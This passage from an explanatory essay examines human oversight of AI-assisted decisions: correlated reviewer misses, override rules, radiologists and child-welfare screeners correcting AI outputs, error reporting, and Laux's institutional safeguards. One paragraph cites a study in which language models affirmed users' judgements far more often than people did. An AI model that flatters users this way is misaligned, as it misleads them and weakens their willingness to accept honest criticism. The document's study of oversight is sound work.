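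Two reviewers can also try hard and miss the same things. If each misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

Share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| | Each misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 40% | 0 | 16% |
| Partly shared misses | 40% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Identical misses | 40% | 1 | 40% |
| Less effort, unrelated misses | 60% | 0 | 36% |
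| Less effort, partly shared misses | 60% | 0.5 | 48% |

With less effort and partly shared misses, two reviewers catch fewer errors than one careful reviewer would alone, and they cost twice as much.

In AI-assisted decisions, two reviewers can miss the same error because both see the same wrong recommendation. The second reviewer also sees the first one's approval, which makes the recommendation look safer. An office can reduce this problem by having the second reviewer record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. But separate judgements don't help with errors that neither person knows how to recognise, such as those that Beck and colleagues' participants needed to know the emissions rules to spot.

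The office could give the two people different duties instead. One handler might check the documents while a colleague phones the applicant. Each then has their own errors to find, so neither can assume that the other has dealt with them, and the phone call may reveal something that isn't in the file. But if the colleague forgets to ask about a partner's income, nobody else is assigned to catch the omission.

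The office also needs a rule for when reviewers disagree. Suppose an AI system gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. Each reviewer, independently of the other reviewers, objects to 60% of the system's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and a successful objection reverses the decision.

| Who can reverse the AI's answer | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
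| One reviewer | 60 | 45 | 91.5% |
| Either of two | 84 | 88 | 89.6% |
| Two who agree | 36 | 2 | 93.4% |
| Any two of three | 65 | 7 | 95.8% |

Letting either reviewer reverse the AI's answer corrects the most errors, but the final decisions are worse than the AI's own. This rule would make more sense if an objection only led to another check, or if a missed error did far more harm than a false alarm.

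The European Union's AI Act has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) discussed an earlier draft of this rule, argued that two people are almost always too few for the group to judge better than its members, and suggested adding a third. The table supports adding a third person, but two who have to agree still do better than one, because the AI's match in effect counts as a third vote. All these gains shrink if the errors overlap.

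### Three radiology departments

A radiologist who disagrees with a colleague can ask what the colleague saw. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied what radiologists do when they disagree with an AI that gives no reasons. The researchers spent ten months observing and interviewing 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. In all three departments studied, radiologists formed their own view before looking at the AI's result, and the two differed in most observed cases.

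| Department | What the AI produced | What radiologists usually did when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Chest (lung cancer) | Circles around possible growths on a CT scan | Examined each circled area again, then kept or changed their view |
| Breast (breast cancer) | Marks on suspicious areas of a mammogram | Glanced at the marks and dismissed them |
| Children's (bone age) | An age in years and months, based on a hand X-ray | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their view |

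Like the others, the chest radiologists could not see the AI's reasoning, but they tested its result against the scan. They zoomed in on the marked area, scrolled through the layers around it, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's earlier scans. In one case, the AI had marked three areas that the radiologist had not. After examining them, the radiologist rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. When the AI was unavailable for another patient, a colleague put the case aside to wait for it and finished the report reluctantly.

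Breast radiologists assessed over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. One called checking the AI "just another step for me to do." They also felt unable to cancel a biopsy merely because the AI had not marked an area that worried them, so the AI could add to their work but seldom reduce it.

In the children's department, radiologists could examine only one X-ray and a textbook with a standard image for each year of age. They could not explain why the AI had chosen, say, 11 years and 8 months. The software could have produced a map of the parts of the X-ray that most affected its answer, but the hospital had not installed that feature.

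Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists examined the AI's results closely: the AI reduced their uncertainty, they had enough time, and they had rich images to explore. Attitudes to AI did not differ noticeably between departments. These reasons are plausible but untested, and with only three departments, many other differences could explain the pattern. Chest radiologists also worked under heavy time pressure, so time alone is unlikely to explain the difference. For an employer, the images seem the most useful of the three reasons. A disagreement with the AI is worth pursuing when there is more evidence to check, such as an earlier scan or, for a council handler, an applicant who can be reached by phone.

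Lebovitz and colleagues call the chest radiologists' approach "engaged" and the other two "unengaged". But the breast radiologists formed their own judgement of every patient, and may have been right to ignore a system that marked so much healthy tissue. The study could not establish which department's diagnoses improved through using AI, because nobody had full records of how patients fared later.

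### Call screeners and faulty risk scores

Evidence from child welfare comes closer to showing that people can correct a real system's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the software also labels an investigation mandatory, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

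The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. For example, database queries sometimes returned a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the software arrived.

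Screeners used the scores. Before the mandatory label existed, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for it. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. But they did not follow the scores blindly. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They were about as likely to investigate a case that should have had the mandatory label when its displayed score was far too low as when it was correct.

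They were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, and still 57% of those that should not have had the label. Below the highest scores, overestimates made little difference to what they did.

The recalculated score is only a prediction, so a decision that agrees with it isn't necessarily right. But social workers' later decisions provide some independent support. Among the cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that screeners investigated, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

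De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the work made these corrections possible:

- Screeners heard the call and could still look up the original records, which often held the information that the score had missed.
- They had time to inspect those records.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the software existed.
- They could depart from the score, although some departures needed a supervisor's approval.

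The researchers could not vary any of these factors, so each remains only a likely explanation. They worry most about the screeners' experience, because people who start after the software arrives may never learn to work from the records. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) later studied the same county and found that senior screeners consistently sent more cases for investigation. Experience may therefore affect how readily screeners send cases for investigation as well as how well they spot a bad score. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed and observed child-welfare workers. They found that how far workers relied on the software depended partly on what information the workers had about a case that the model lacked.

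GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers' decisions in the county had smaller racial disparities than the software's recommendations. Rittenhouse (2026) nevertheless found that introducing the software there reduced disparities between Black and White children in who was investigated and who was removed from home. These findings can both be true if workers and software together produced smaller disparities than either would have alone.

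### Turning disagreements into improvements

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have noticed the fault if the software had shown them the facts behind each score. The screeners seem to have corrected many individual cases without tracing the common cause. A common cause is easy to miss when each person sees only a few of the errors. If a fault affects one claim in 200 and ten council handlers each decide 100 claims a month, each handler will meet the fault about once every two months and may dismiss it, while the office will meet it five times a month.

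A case conference is a regular meeting where colleagues work through difficult cases together. The council could hold one each month on a dozen claims. Most would be claims where a handler and the system disagreed, but a few should be ones where they agreed, because both may have made the same error. Laux warns that groups can amplify their members' errors when people follow whoever speaks first. Everyone should write down their own answer before they see the system's proposal or discuss the claim.

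The meeting then has to decide what went wrong. If the handler lacked some knowledge, other handlers may need the same training. If colleagues cannot agree on the right answer, the office may need a clearer rule. The statistics tutors needed one even though they could share odd conversations with one another. If the system was wrong, somebody has to tell its developers.

A report to developers should include the case, the system's answer, the answer the office thinks is right, the evidence for it and any similar cases. The office should not send every override. Of the 60 overrides in the handler's log shown earlier, 20 were wrong, so developers who treated them all as corrections would teach the system one mistake for every two improvements. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes using the decisions that experts make consistently to improve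 such systems. That would filter out one person's odd decisions, but not a mistake that all the experts share. Developers should also reply to reports, or handlers may come to doubt that they have any effect, as the tutors did.

People will bring their own mistakes to a meeting only if doing so does not harm them. Protected overrides would cover officers who reasonably departed from the system, but people who reasonably accepted a wrong answer need protection too. Suppose a handler approves an award based on a forged payslip that looked genuine. In a useful review, colleagues ask what anybody could have noticed in the time available, and whether a call to the employer should become routine for such claims. The handler's manager should not use the answers in an appraisal, but if the handler never opened the file, the manager should deal with that.

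American aviation has had a similar arrangement since 1976. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and it did not involve a crime or an accident. This shows that an industry can sustain such a system for decades, but not that the same routine would improve AI-assisted decisions. The case for these meetings and reports in the council office rests on argument rather than experiments. The council could test them by introducing them in a random half of its teams and comparing how many seeded errors each half catches after six months.

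### People around the system

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight consists mainly of these contacts between people. Banks's reason, which draws on Pakarinen and Huising, is that expertise exists only through relationships, as a teacher's does in teaching students, whereas the usual view is that a professional has expertise and applies it to an AI's output. If Banks is right, the quality of oversight depends on how the people who use a system relate to each other, to its developers and to the people it affects.

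Banks worries that AI will weaken the relations among users. A precise score or a fluent answer may make someone feel certain enough not to ask a colleague. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that affirmed them. People who get used to such agreement may find criticism from colleagues harder to take.

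The essay is an opinion piece, and this part of its argument goes beyond the evidence. The study of affirmation concerned chatbots, not risk scores, and does not show that professionals consult one another less. In the hospital that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, radiologists normally asked colleagues for an opinion only when they were especially unsure. An employer could check whether its staff consult one another less by counting how often they discuss cases before and after it introduces a system.

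The argument about developers has better support. Users can help correct data, monitor models and explain what an output means in practice. The screeners in Allegheny County, for example, knew things about families that the software had missed. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that developers, employers and users should share oversight, and that nearly all of it currently falls on users.

### Overseers who may be unreliable

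Closer relations could also make oversight worse. Colleagues who like each other may overlook each other's mistakes, and an auditor who wants another contract may be lenient with a developer. Laux therefore assumes that overseers will sometimes lack competence or have bad incentives, and designs institutions to guard against both. This use of distrust comes from democratic theory. Elections and independent courts exist partly because citizens distrust those in power, and these safeguards can give citizens good reason to trust the government.

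Laux distinguishes people who influence a decision as it happens, such as the council's handlers, from people who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal panels. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a newer taxonomy. Laux proposes six principles, applied here to the council.

| Principle | What the council might do | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
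| Justification | Publish evidence that its handlers can catch the system's errors | People may disagree about what a fair decision is |
| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditor every few years | Each new auditor has to learn the system |
| Collective decisions | Have several people decide difficult appeals | Groups can become more extreme or amplify errors |
| Limited powers | Let another body challenge the auditor | That body may know less than the auditor |
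| Justiciability and accountability | Let applicants appeal and seek compensation for careless oversight | Applicants need to know how the oversight worked |
| Transparency | Say whether a person really made each decision, and how well its reviewers perform | The public has to be able to understand the information |

Laux did not test these proposals, which are mainly for public bodies. Laux expects all six to improve incentives where they apply, but is less sure that they will make overseers more competent. Changing auditors regularly could even make them less competent.

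That uncertainty matters because many of the errors in the experiments came from people who had nothing to gain by them, such as Skitka's students, who followed wrong instructions. Justification seems the most valuable of the six principles because it would require the council to find out whether its overseers catch errors. It would also apply to the other safeguards, so a council that wanted a second reviewer on every claim would first have to show that two reviewers catch more errors than one.
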